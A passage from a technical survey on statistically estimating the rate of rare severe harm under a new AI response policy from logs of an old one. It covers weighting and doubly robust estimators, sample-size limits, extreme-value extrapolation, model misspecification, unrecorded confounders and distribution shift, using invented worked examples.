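A single bound on the distribution covers any number of Lipschitz risk measures, and checking several does not lower the confidence level. Huang and colleagues prove such bounds for both weighting and their doubly robust estimator. The doubly robust bound does not shrink when the outcome model is good, and they leave finding a tighter one as an open problem. For the log in the worked example, the doubly robust bound is nearly five times as wide as their simplest bound for weighting, although the doubly robust estimator is not necessarily less precise than weighting.

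Before using a published formula, the analyst should check what α means in it. In the formulas above, α is the tail fraction, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. Kallus and colleagues use γ for the remaining fraction, so the same tail has γ = 0.95. Huang and colleagues write the tail fraction as 1 − α in their definition but as α in their multiple. Putting 0.95 into D/α for the worst 5% would give about 1.05D instead of 20D.

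Most of these papers also study rewards or returns, where low outcomes are the bad ones. If an analyst enters harm scores unchanged into software written for returns, the software will average the least harmful requests. In the worked example, that average is zero under both policies. Negating each harm score fixes this, and a lower bound on the tail average of returns then becomes an upper bound on the tail average of harm. Negation also improves precision when the software weights the CDF, because the CDF of −Y is the exceedance curve of Y, which the previous section showed is the better curve to weight for severe harm.

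### Universal Off-Policy Evaluation

Chandak and colleagues' method, also from 2021, bounds the distribution more closely by allowing a different margin of error at each score. The analyst chooses several key points on the scale and calculates a confidence interval for the weighted distribution at each. The error rates of these intervals must add up to the overall rate, for instance 5%. Because a cumulative distribution never falls, the method can bound its value between two key points using the lower limit at the point below and the upper limit at the point above. The resulting band contains the whole true distribution with at least 95% probability, for any sample size.

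To bound a quantity, the analyst finds its lowest and highest values among all distributions that fit inside the band. For the mean, quantiles and tail averages, these come directly from the band's edges. Suppose a band for the worked example puts the number of requests per 100,000 that reach levels 1, 10 and 100 at 850 to 1,050, 90 to 190, and 0 to 20. This invented band gives the following limits:

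| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.0166 | 0.0456 |
| 99.9% quantile | 1 | 10 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 9.1 | 28 |

All three rows are correct at once with at least 95% probability, because they are all true whenever the band contains the true distribution. The method also works on a coarse scale, where it gives a range of possible levels for each quantile. An upper limit on the mean or tail average of harm requires a known maximum score, because the band cannot rule out a small share of requests with scores beyond the last key point.

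If the analyst chooses the key points on separate data, the choice affects the band's width but not its validity. More key points leave smaller gaps between them but widen each interval. Chandak and colleagues used about log n key points and set aside 5% of the data to place them. They also suggest tuning the band for a single quantity. A developer who cares about severe harm could assign most of the permitted error rate to level 100, which would narrow the interval there and widen the intervals for milder harm.

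The band can also allow for a change in the mix of requests after launch. If the developer assumes that this change will shift no cumulative probability by more than ε, the band widens by ε on each side. Even ε = 0.0001 raises the upper limit on the average of the worst 0.1% from 28 to 37.

A bootstrap version gives narrower intervals. It resamples the log with replacement many times, recalculates the quantity on each resampled dataset, and takes the interval from the spread of the results after correcting for bias and skewness. The coverage of these intervals is not guaranteed, and each quantity needs its own. They are least trustworthy for the rarest harm. If the log contains no score of 100, neither does any resampled dataset, so the interval for the probability of that score is zero to zero.

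Chandak and colleagues tested both versions on a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, a simulated recommender system and a grid world, with 30 trials each. The guaranteed bounds on the mean were competitive with those from an existing method designed only for means. The guaranteed bounds on the variance often needed about a tenth as much data as a specialised method. Bounds on the variance and the tail average shrank more slowly than those on the median, and the bootstrap intervals were much narrower throughout. Overlap was favorable in the recommender and the grid world, where the logging policies followed the target policy at least half the time, so no single decision had a weight above 2.

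The method uses only weighting, so it cannot reduce noise with an outcome model. This limitation matters for common outcomes but much less for rare severe harm.

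## How rare a harm the logs can measure

In the worked example, the new policy's probability of a score of 100 is 0.000064. Estimating this probability with a relative standard error of 20% requires about 1.1 million logged interactions from the old policy. If the developer ran the new policy instead, about 390,000 interactions would be enough.

Let p be the probability of reaching a given harm level under the new policy, r the relative standard error that the analyst wants, and s the probability of reaching the level given context and action. Plain weighting averages w times a yes-or-no variable, so its variance with n records is (E_β[w²s] − p²)/n. Setting the standard error equal to rp and solving for n gives

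$$n=\frac{\mathbb E_\beta[w^2 s]-p^2}{r^2p^2}\approx\frac{\mathbb E_\beta[w^2 s]}{r^2p^2}.$$

For a score of 100, only borderline requests contribute:

1. The numerator is 0.1 × (0.2 × 3² × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.5² × 0.0001) = 0.000182.
2. The denominator is 0.2² × 0.000064² = 1.64 × 10⁻¹⁰.
3. Dividing gives 1.11 million records.

With data from the new policy, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to about 1/(r²p), which is 25/0.000064 ≈ 390,000. The old log has to be 2.84 times as large because the severe cases that the new policy would cause have an average weight of 2.84.

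| Harm level | Probability under the new policy | Records from the old policy | Records from the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.0095 | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| At least 10 | 0.00137 | 50,000 | 18,000 |
| 100 | 0.000064 | 1,110,000 | 390,000 |

The log of 1.1 million records should contain about 31 with a score of 100, which are worth 25 equally weighted ones. If the old policy had fully answered only 2% of borderline requests instead of 20%, each of those answers would have a weight of 30, and the developer would need 11 million records.

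At one million requests a day, the system would produce 1.1 million records in just over a day, though each record also needs a harm score. Collecting enough records to measure a harm one thousand times rarer would take three years.

Detecting an increase in severe harm takes less data than measuring its probability. The analyst can estimate the increase by replacing w with w − 1. In the example, the true increase is 0.000036, and about 500,000 records give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level.

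A smaller log may contain no severe cases, which would make the weighted estimate zero. With 100,000 records, the chance of this is about 6%. The analyst can still give an upper limit. If n independent records contain no severe cases, the probability of a severe case under the old policy is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The probability under the new policy is at most the largest weight, here 3, times the probability under the old one, so it is below about 9/n, or 9 per 100,000.

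A better estimator cannot remove this limit in general. *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025) proves that, on some problems, every estimator has a substantial chance of an error proportional to √(E_β[w²]/n). The proof uses an outcome that the logging policy seldom produces. If the log happens to contain no such outcome, it is consistent with two environments in which the quantity being estimated has different values. The same problem arises when the log lacks overlap.

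### How much an outcome model can save

The sample sizes above are for plain weighting. A doubly robust estimator needs almost as many records at the severe end, which follows from the variance formulas that Huang and colleagues published. In the worked example, the three parts in those formulas have these shares of the weighted estimator's variance:

| Source of variance | At least 1 | At least 10 | Score 100 |
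|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the outcome | 97.0% | 98.1% | 99.90% |
| Mix of contexts | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| Chance in the action | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.08% |

A perfect outcome model removes only the last row. For a score of 100, that reduces the records needed by about 850 out of 1.1 million (about 0.1%).

The general limit takes two steps to derive. Let s_max be the highest probability of reaching the level for any context and action. After a perfect model has removed its part, at least the chance in the outcome remains, and

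$$\mathbb E_\beta[w^2s(1-s)]\ \ge\ (1-s_{\max})\,\mathbb E_\beta[w^2s].$$

The total variance per record is at most E_β[w²s], so the model can remove at most a fraction s_max of it. In the example, s_max is 0.001, so the model can reduce the variance by at most 0.1%. To halve the variance, a model would need to identify requests on which the probability of severe harm is at least 50%.

The theory of extreme quantiles contains a related result. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies an estimator whose variance includes a term for the information the context gives about the outcome. The paper shows that this term becomes negligible far enough into the tail if the average of s² shrinks faster than the average of s, a result it credits to Zhang (2018). Its variance estimate leaves the term out.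 If the condition fails, this makes the confidence intervals too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow.

The condition fails when harm is predictable. Suppose that all the severe harm in the worked example comes from one in a thousand borderline requests, and that these requests can be identified from the context. Suppose also that a full answer to such a request always scores 100, while a cautious answer scores 100 only 10% of the time. The overall probabilities stay the same, and plain weighting still needs 1.1 million records. But a perfect outcome model now removes 77% of the variance, which reduces the number of records needed to 260,000, fewer than counting harm directly under the new policy would require. A developer with such a model could also use it to refuse those requests.

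For most rare harms, then, double robustness is mainly useful for reducing bias. If the logging probability is wrongly taken to be 0.4 instead of 0.2, as in the first worked example, plain weighting converges to 3.5 per 100,000 instead of 6.4 as the log grows. A correct outcome model would bring the estimate back to 6.4, but it would have to be fitted to only about 31 scores of 100.

### Uniform bounds and a threshold fixed in advance

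Huang and colleagues' guarantees hold at every harm level at once, for any sample size. For weighting, the largest error in the distribution is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than either of these:

$$\sqrt{\frac{8w_{\max}^2\log(4/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \frac{4w_{\max}\log(4/\delta)}{n}+2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb E_\beta[w^2]\log(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound on the right takes the variance of the weights into account. In the worked example w_max is 3 and E_β[w²] is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. With δ = 0.05 and the same 1.1 million records, the bounds compare as follows with intervals for a score of 100 alone:

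| 95% bound | Largest error | As a multiple of 0.000064 |
|---|---|---|
| All levels, weighting, simplest form | 0.017 | 265 |
| All levels, weighting, variance-sensitive form | 0.006 | 93 |
| All levels, doubly robust | 0.084 | 1,300 |
| One level, Bernstein's inequality | 0.000038 | 0.6 |
| One level, normal approximation | 0.000025 | 0.4 |

Even with a log large enough to estimate the probability of the worst harm to within 20%, all three uniform bounds are useless for that harm. The log would need about 9 billion records for the variance-sensitive bound to shrink to the size of that probability.

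The difference comes from the variance each bound uses. The uniform bound contains E_β[w²], which is 1.1 however rare the harm is. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded variables, uses the variance at the chosen level, which is 0.000182. The figure in the table assumes that the analyst knows this variance, and estimating it widens the interval somewhat. The normal approximation is rough with only 31 severe cases, but its interval of 3.9 to 8.9 per 100,000 is still informative.

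Having to fix the level in advance is a minor restriction when the scale has few levels, because the analyst can include them all and divide the error rate among them. With three levels above zero, this makes the normal intervals about 22% wider.

### Extrapolating beyond the observed cases

When the log contains too few severe cases to count, the analyst can fit a curve to the moderately severe ones and extend it. The usual method, peaks over threshold, keeps only the scores above a high threshold u. For many distributions, the amount by which these scores exceed u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

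$$\Pr(Y-u>z\mid Y>u)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale σ stretches the curve, and the shape ξ determines how fast the tail falls. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, in which the probability falls as a power of the score. At ξ = 0 the probability falls exponentially, and a negative ξ implies a maximum possible score. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) compares the approximation to the central limit theorem because both hold under similarly weak conditions.

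To apply this to a new policy, the analyst would estimate the probability of harm exceeding u with the weighted or doubly robust estimator, fit the curve to the weighted exceedances, and multiply the probability by the fitted curve. In an invented example, harm is money lost, one interaction in a thousand costs more than $1,000, and σ is $1,000.

| Shape ξ | Losses above $20,000, per million | Losses above $100,000, per million |
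|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 9.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 22 | 2.3 |

With n_exc unweighted exceedances, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√n_exc. If the true shape is 0.5, a hundred exceedances give a standard error of 0.15, so estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 are both quite possible. The resulting estimates of the probability of a larger loss differ 12-fold at $20,000 and about 200-fold at $100,000, though in practice errors in σ partly offset errors in ξ. The average loss beyond the threshold is u + σ/(1 − ξ), which grows without limit as ξ approaches 1, so *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which applies the method to a policy's losses, requires a shape below 1.

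The threshold is also hard to choose, because setting it high enough for the approximation to hold may leave too few exceedances to fit.

### Extreme quantiles from weighted data

Researchers have developed this kind of extrapolation for weighted data mainly in studies of how a treatment changes an extreme quantile. The right method depends on np, the expected number of outcomes beyond the quantile. As Deuber and colleagues recount, Zhang showed in 2018 that the weighted estimate of the quantile is approximately normal when np is large. When only a few outcomes lie beyond the quantile, this approximation fails, and Zhang proposed a bootstrap that draws samples smaller than the original. Neither method works for quantiles beyond the data, where np is close to zero.

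Deuber and colleagues extrapolate to those. They start from a less extreme quantile q̂, which a share τ of outcomes exceeds, and estimate the shape with a weighted version of the Hill estimator, an average of log-ratios. In the notation used here, the two steps are

$$\hat\gamma=\frac1{n\tau}\sum_{i:\,Y_i>\hat q}w_i\log\frac{Y_i}{\hat q},\qquad \hat Q(1-p)=\hat q\,\Big(\frac{\tau}{p}\Big)^{\hat\gamma}.$$

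For heavy tails, γ is the same quantity as ξ. If one loss in a thousand exceeds $1,000 and γ is 0.5, then one in 100,000 exceeds $1,000 × 100^0.5 = $10,000. When extrapolating from a probability τ (here one in a thousand) to a smaller probability p (here one in 100,000), the relative error in the estimated loss is about log(τ/p) times the error in γ̂. Each further factor of ten in rarity therefore adds 2.3 times the error in γ̂, so the theory limits how far the extrapolation can go.

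In simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 records and heavy-tailed outcomes, Deuber and colleagues' estimator had the lowest mean squared error in almost all settings, and their 90% intervals had close to the intended coverage. Zhang's intervals had good coverage when five outcomes were expected beyond the quantile, but their coverage could be far too low at more extreme quantiles. Deuber and colleagues also estimated how college education changes the highest wages among 805 American men. At the 99.9% quantile, which fewer than one man is expected to exceed, their interval was much narrower than Zhang's. Part of that precision comes from assuming that wages still follow a power law there, which 805 records are too few to confirm.

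Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to quantiles that depend on context in *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes*. They assume that the conditional quantiles are linear in the context variables, which means the tail has the same shape in every context. A safety analyst could not assume this, since some kinds of request may have heavier tails than others.

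A more basic weakness is that the Hill estimator depends on where the scale starts. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, added the same constant to all outcomes, which leaves the true difference between two quantiles unchanged. Deuber and colleagues' estimates drifted, and the coverage of their intervals dropped rapidly. In the example of monetary losses, suppose that losses above $1,000 follow an exact power law and that every interaction also has a fixed cost of $1,000. Even with unlimited data, adding the fixed cost would lower the estimated shape from 0.5 to 0.31 and the estimated one-in-100,000 loss (after subtracting the fixed cost) from $10,000 to about $7,200. Yu and colleagues remove the problem by working with differences between quantiles, but their estimates vary more. This weakness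 matters for harm scores because they seldom have a natural zero beyond "no harm".

These methods use weighting alone. Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data*, combine extreme value theory with a doubly robust estimator. They consider damage from outside events such as storms, where the data include each event's size and damage grows as a known or estimated power of that size. They divide the damage by that power of the size, estimate the treatment's effect on the scaled damage with a doubly robust formula, and multiply the estimate by a factor calculated from the tail of the event sizes.

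The test used 1,000 records of real wave and surge heights with simulated treatments and damage. The usual doubly robust estimator, applied to the extreme records without a tail model, gave effects between 7.9 and 41.9. The new estimator gave 0.13 to 0.43, close to the reference values of 0.13 to 0.20 from the remaining 1,894 records. But the reference values came from the same extrapolation formula, so the test favors methods that use it. The theory also holds only if the size of the event is independent of both context and treatment. That assumption is reasonable for storms, but the severity of harm from an AI system usually depends on what the user asked and how the system answered.

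### Tail shapes in language-model scores

Zhou's study of toxicity scores, in which the apparent heavy tails of all four models disappeared on the log-odds scale, also shows how easily an analyst can find a tail shape that is not there. Zhou asked whether two models with practically equal means and tail averages could differ in shape, and fixed the rules before the main runs. A pair of models had to meet five conditions:

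- Their mean scores are practically equal.
- So are the averages of their worst 10% of scores.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- The generalized Pareto distribution passes a goodness-of-fit test for both.
- The estimated shapes stay nearly constant when the threshold moves.

The shapes then had to differ by more than 0.10 and have confidence intervals that did not overlap. The scores came from the toxicity classifier Detoxify.

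In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to have a clear effect. The model's estimated shape rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and the goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit, but only 100 scores lay above the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 between two light-tailed models takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, and Zhou's stricter rule would still miss a true difference of that size about half the time.

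On the log-odds scale, one pair of models met the criteria for a difference at the 97% threshold, but at none of the other four thresholds. It failed the stability condition, so none of the six pairs passed.

The result is weaker evidence about tail shapes in general. Only one pair had means and tail averages close enough to compare, and its tail shapes differed by 0.095, just under the limit. The final fits also used only the top 1% of 30,000 scores, about 300 per model, below the protocol's minimum of 500.

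The heavy tails on the original scale could not have been real, because a positive shape implies that scores have no maximum and Detoxify's cannot exceed 1. A bounded score can look heavy-tailed far below its maximum, but close to the maximum the scores pile up and push the estimated shape towards −1. For the model Mistral-Nemo, the estimate was 1.21 at the 95% threshold and −1.01 at the 99% threshold. The classifier also stops separating degrees of harm near the maximum. It gave a fictional threat of violence, a football fan's complaint and a quoted argument scores within 0.003 of each other.

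The log-odds scale removes the ceiling, but it cannot recover differences in severity that the classifier never measured. Removing the ceiling also does not guarantee that the generalized Pareto distribution will fit. The distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test in every case when Zhou scored the same completions by how improbable they were under another language model, a measure with no upper limit.

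The method also fails when the scale is coarse. In the worked example, a score of at least 10 can only be 10 or 100, so there is no curve to fit. An analyst could still draw a power law through the probabilities of reaching 1 and 10 and extend it to 100. That would give 19.8 per 100,000 for the new policy, about three times the true 6.4, and 4.4 for the old policy, compared with a true 2.8. Assigning different numbers to the same levels would change both estimates.

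### Whether to extrapolate

The best evidence for extrapolation in language models comes from Jones and colleagues, who forecast how likely the most dangerous query in a large deployment is to produce a harmful output. They estimated this probability for each query in a small test set, transformed it with two logarithms so that it had no ceiling, and fitted a straight line to the ten highest values. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values was too low 72% of the time.

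The forecasts depend heavily on which queries the test set contains, since ten of them determine the line, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Still, the method can give warning before a failure occurs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also reports reliable predictions for unseen queries, based on estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725. The set contains 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, so the unseen ones may have closely resembled those already tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that a fixed forecasting method predicts its tail risk more accurately.

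These methods use a continuous risk for each query, which an analyst can measure by sampling the model many times or reading its output probabilities. An ordinary log has only one response per request and usually no measure of that risk. Extrapolating from logs is therefore easiest to justify when harm is an amount that varies widely, such as money lost or hours of disruption, and the log holds hundreds of moderately severe cases. For harm more severe than any in the log, the alternative is an upper limit on its probability, such as 9/n, which may be far too high to be useful.

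Extrapolating from moderate harms to the worst ones can fail because the two may have different causes. If most losses above $1,000 come from calculation errors and losses above $100,000 come from fraud, the smaller losses are little help in estimating the larger ones, even if the curve fits the logged cases well. A new safety policy makes this problem worse if it permits answers that are usually harmless but occasionally catastrophic, because such answers add almost nothing to the moderate cases used to fit the curve. An analyst who extrapolates anyway should show the estimate for a range of thresholds, separate it from results at thresholds where the log contains enough cases to count directly, and explain why the worst harms would arise in the same way as the moderate ones.

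## When the models are wrong or a cause of harm is unrecorded

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the analyst knows the old policy's action probabilities. When the analyst has to estimate them, the doubly robust estimate is still consistent as long as one of the two models is right. It is also approximately normal in large samples, as Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) state in *Comment*. Neither property is guaranteed when both models are wrong, which Dudík and colleagues observe is quite often the case in practice.

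### The bias at one harm level

Let β̂(a | x) be the estimated probability that the old policy takes action a, and ŝ the predicted probability that the harm score reaches level t. In context x, a record's average contribution to the doubly robust estimate is

$$\sum_a\pi\,\hat s+\sum_a\beta\,\frac{\pi}{\hat\beta}\,(s-\hat s).$$

Subtracting the true value, Σπs, and averaging over contexts gives the bias:

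$$\text{Bias}(t)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\Big(1-\frac{\beta(a\mid x)}{\hat\beta(a\mid x)}\Big)\big(\hat s(t;x,a)-s(t;x,a)\big)\Big].$$

The bias is the relative error in the action probability times the error in the outcome model, averaged over the target policy, as in Dudík and colleagues' result for mean rewards. The relative error is the error divided by the estimated probability, so underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. If the true probability is 0.2, an estimate of 0.4 gives a relative error of 0.5, an estimate of 0.1 gives −1, and an estimate of 0.001 gives −199.

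In the worked example, suppose the analyst estimates that the old policy answered borderline requests fully with probability 0.25, when the truth is 0.2. Suppose the outcome model also gives such an answer a 0.0002 chance of scoring 100, when the truth is 0.001. Its predictions for cautious answers are correct. The relative error is 1 − 0.2/0.25 = 0.2, and the outcome model's error is −0.0008. Full answers to borderline requests make up 0.1 × 0.6 of the new policy's interactions, so the bias of the doubly robust estimate is 0.06 × 0.2 × (−0.0008) = −0.0000096, or about −1 per 100,000. The true value is 6.4 per 100,000. The direct method gives 1.6 (75% too low), weighting gives 5.2 (18% too low) and the doubly robust estimate is 5.4 (15% too low).

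The doubly robust estimate is hardly better than weighting because the outcome model predicts only a fifth of the severe harm that full answers cause, so it can remove only a fifth of the error that the wrong weights cause for those answers.

An outcome model this poor in the tail can look good overall. If its predictions for milder harm are right, the direct method estimates the harm rate exactly but the mean score 16% too low. The model's average squared error in predicting a score of 100 is only about 0.05% higher than a perfect model's, because almost all of that error comes from chance. Huang and colleagues found a related pattern on their handwritten-digit data, where the direct method's error for the distribution looked competitive but its estimates of the risk measures were relatively poor.

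### Kang and Schafer's simulation

Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested what happens when both models are wrong but look right. They simulated an outcome with a mean of 210 that was missing for half of the records. It averaged 200 where it was observed and 220 where it was missing. Four variables determined both the outcome and its chance of being observed, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of them. The wrong models' predictions still had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the right ones, and the usual checks gave little warning. Over 1,000 samples of 1,000 records, the root mean squared errors were as follows:

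| Models | Regression alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1.17 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| Only the outcome model wrong | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Only the probabilities wrong | 1.17 | 12.10 | 1.49 |
| Both wrong | 1.72 | 12.10 | 157.21 |

The error of 157 comes mostly from a few samples. The median error was 5.3 for the doubly robust estimator, 2.8 for weighting and 1.2 for regression. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, repeated the simulation and traced their worst estimate, −2,213, to a single record. Its true probability of being observed was about 1 in 39, but the fitted model estimated 1 in 17,068, which makes the relative error in the bias formula about −440. Larger samples are more likely to contain such a record, and in Kang and Schafer's results the error grew from 13 with 200 records to 157 with 1,000. Two less fragile estimators that also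 combined both models had errors of 2.1 and 3.3, but no combined estimator that Kang and Schafer tried beat regression alone.

Robins and colleagues replied that no estimator is reliable when the weights vary this much, and that the example happened to favor regression. They then swapped which outcomes were observed and which were missing. With both models wrong and 1,000 records, regression now had an error of 5.2, the doubly robust estimators had errors between 3.0 and 3.4, and plain weighting had the lowest error, 2.5. Tan (2007), in another *Comment*, points out that the theory does not guarantee that either regression or a doubly robust estimator will do better when both models are wrong.

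In their *Rejoinder* (2007), Kang and Schafer denied having picked an example to favor regression. They had modelled it on a study of dieting among adolescent girls and expected to show the benefits of using two models. Regression did well, they explained, because its overpredictions and underpredictions for the missing outcomes nearly cancelled out, but analysts with real logs cannot know whether their errors will cancel.

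Tsiatis and Davidian suggest a hybrid that uses the outcome model alone wherever the estimated action probability is very small. This would have prevented the worst failures in the simulation. The serious drawback for severe harm is that the estimate would then depend on the outcome model for actions the old policy seldom took, where the log has the fewest severe cases for fitting that model.

### Checking the models at the severe level

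An outcome model can be accurate overall and still be wrong about severe harm, so the analyst should check its calibration at the harm level of interest. To do this, the analyst groups the logged records by action and estimated action probability, then compares the predicted and actual numbers of severe cases in each group. A log of 1.1 million requests contains about 22,000 full answers to borderline requests. The faulty model predicts 4.4 scores of 100 among them, while the log should contain about 22, so the model clearly fails the check. With 100,000 requests, the model predicts 0.4 and the expected number is 2, but there is a 14% chance that the log contains none, in which case the check would miss the error. The check is least reliable when severe cases are few, which is also when a good outcome model is hardest to fit.

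Robins and colleagues propose calculating the doubly robust estimate for every combination of several outcome models and several models of the action probabilities. With an unlimited log, the worked example gives these values per 100,000 requests:

| Old policy's estimated probability of a full answer | No severe harm predicted | Predicted chance 0.0002 | Predicted chance 0.001 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
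| 0.2 (right) | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

If the action probabilities are right, changing the outcome model makes no difference, so the estimates agree across the row. They also agree down the column if the outcome model is right.

For rare harm, the comparison across a row is much more powerful. Two estimates with the same weights but different outcome models differ by

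$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,d(x_i,a)-w_i\,d(x_i,a_i)\Big],$$

where d is the difference between the two models' predictions. The harm scores have cancelled out, so this comparison can expose wrong action probabilities even in a log without a single severe case. Comparing estimates down a column depends on the severe cases themselves and is therefore as noisy as the other checks on the outcome model. Agreement is also weaker evidence than disagreement: as Robins and colleagues warn, a wrong model can pass because the test has too little power to reject it.

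### When the confidence interval is valid

The usual 95% interval allows for random variation but not for bias, so it is valid only if the bias is much smaller than the standard error. The bias can be no larger than the product of the typical sizes of the two errors:

$$|\text{Bias}(t)|\ \le\ \Big\|1-\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\Big\|\cdot\|\hat s-s\|,$$

where ‖·‖ is the root mean square over the target policy's contexts and actions. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the product has to shrink faster than that, for instance because each error shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/4). This product-rate condition leaves room for flexible machine-learning models that learn slowly.

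The condition describes what happens as the log grows, so it does not show whether a particular log is large enough. With 1.1 million records, n^(−1/4) is about 0.03. Two errors of that size could produce a bias of almost 0.001, which is 15 times the probability of a score of 100 and about 90 times its standard error. For rare harm, the outcome model's error must be small compared with the probability of that harm, and general convergence rates do not guarantee this.

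A larger log can make the interval less reliable if the models do not improve, for example because both leave out the same feature of the request. In the worked example, the bias stays at about 1 per 100,000. With 1.1 million records, the standard error is also about 1 per 100,000, and the 95% interval contains the true value about 85% of the time. With 10 million records, the standard error falls to 0.34, and the interval contains the true value only about 20% of the time. Kang and Schafer's rule of thumb is that intervals start to become less reliable once the bias exceeds about 40% of the standard error. Dudík and colleagues' finite-sample bound avoids the problem by adding the product of the two models' errors as a separate term, but the analyst has to know limits on both errors to use it.

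### Recorded action probabilities

If the system stored the old policy's action probabilities, the relative error in the bias formula is zero for every record, so a poor outcome model causes no bias at any harm level. Stored probabilities also prevent failures like the one in Kang and Schafer's simulation, where a fitted model turned a weight of 39 into 17,068.

The log must store the probability of the action that reached the user. If a router chooses a full answer with probability 0.2 and a later filter sometimes replaces that answer with a refusal, 0.2 is the wrong probability to store, whether the user received the full answer or the refusal.

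Estimating the probabilities of the logged actions can reduce the variance, even when the analyst knows the true probabilities. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. If the analyst replaces the known probability of an action with the share of logged requests of the same kind that received it, the weighted estimate is algebraically identical to a doubly robust estimate whose outcome model is the average logged outcome for each kind of request and action. In large samples, its error is never greater than with the true probabilities, but in small samples, estimating the probabilities adds bias. Using estimated probabilities in a doubly robust estimator also lowers the variance if the outcome model is wrong, but makes no difference to the variance in large samples if the outcome model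 is right.

Estimating the probabilities helps very little for severe harm. In the worked example, it can reduce the variance by at most as much as a perfect outcome model would, which is 0.08% for a score of 100. The result also assumes that the fitted model can represent the old policy correctly, which was difficult in Li's benchmark. A developer who has recorded probabilities should therefore use them for severe harm, and use the estimated ones to check the logging system.

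### Causes that the log does not contain

Every method so far assumes that the log contains all the information that influenced both the action and the harm. Doubly robust methods for missing data rely on an equivalent assumption, which Kang and Schafer call unrealistic in many applications. Human review is a common reason that the assumption fails for safety logs.

Suppose a reviewer under the old policy decided which borderline requests got a full answer, using account notes that are not in the log. The notes identify 10% of these requests as coming from people with harmful intentions. A full answer to one of these suspicious requests scores 100 with probability 0.01, and a full answer to any other borderline request never does, so the average probability is still 0.001. A cautious answer to any borderline request scores 100 with probability 0.0001. The reviewer approved full answers for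 2% of the suspicious requests and 22% of the others, or 20% overall. The new policy is automatic, ignores the notes and answers 60% of borderline requests fully.

Only 1% of the logged full answers went to suspicious users, so a logged full answer scores 100 with probability 0.0001, a tenth of the true average. An outcome model fitted to the log gives this same probability, as do weights based on the overall approval rate of 20%. The direct method, weighting and the doubly robust estimator therefore all give 1.0 per 100,000, the same as under the old policy, while the true value under the new policy is 6.4.

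None of the earlier checks would reveal the error. The outcome model is perfectly calibrated on the log, the estimated action probabilities match the logged frequencies, and every combination of models gives the same estimate. More data would reduce the estimate's variance but not its bias.

The developer can instead ask how strong the unrecorded information would have to be to change the decision. Suppose it altered the old policy's probability of the action taken by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. Each true weight is then between w/Γ and Γw, and so

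$$\frac{S_{\text{IPW}}(t)}{\Gamma}\ \le\ S_\pi(t)\ \le\ \Gamma\,S_{\text{IPW}}(t),$$

where S_IPW(t) is the value that weighting approaches with unlimited data. In the example the reviewer approved suspicious requests a tenth as often as the overall rate suggests, so Γ is 10 and the upper limit is 10 per 100,000. If the developer can accept at most 3 per 100,000, the new policy is safe only if Γ is no more than 3. The log cannot establish this, but people who know how the reviewers worked may be able to judge it.

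Collecting the missing information is better. Once the notes are in the log, full answers to suspicious requests get a weight of 0.6/0.02 = 30 and the bias disappears. However, estimating the probability of a score of 100 to within 20% then takes about 11 million records instead of 1.1 million. Another solution, as with missing overlap, is a small randomised test in which the system decides a random share of borderline requests without the reviewer, and the analyst uses only those requests for the estimate.

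### A different mix of requests after release

Even a perfect estimate predicts future harm only if the mix of requests stays the same, and new users or attackers may change it. If the developer can specify the change, the estimate is easy to adjust. In the worked example, severe harm comes only from borderline requests, so if their share rises from 10% to 20%, the probability of a score of 100 doubles to 12.8 per 100,000.

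Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, address changes that nobody can specify in advance. They estimate the worst average outcome over all distributions within a distance δ of the logged one. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Rewritten for harm, the worst case is

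$$\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\log\mathbb E\big[e^{Y_\pi/\lambda}\big]+\lambda\delta\Big\}.$$

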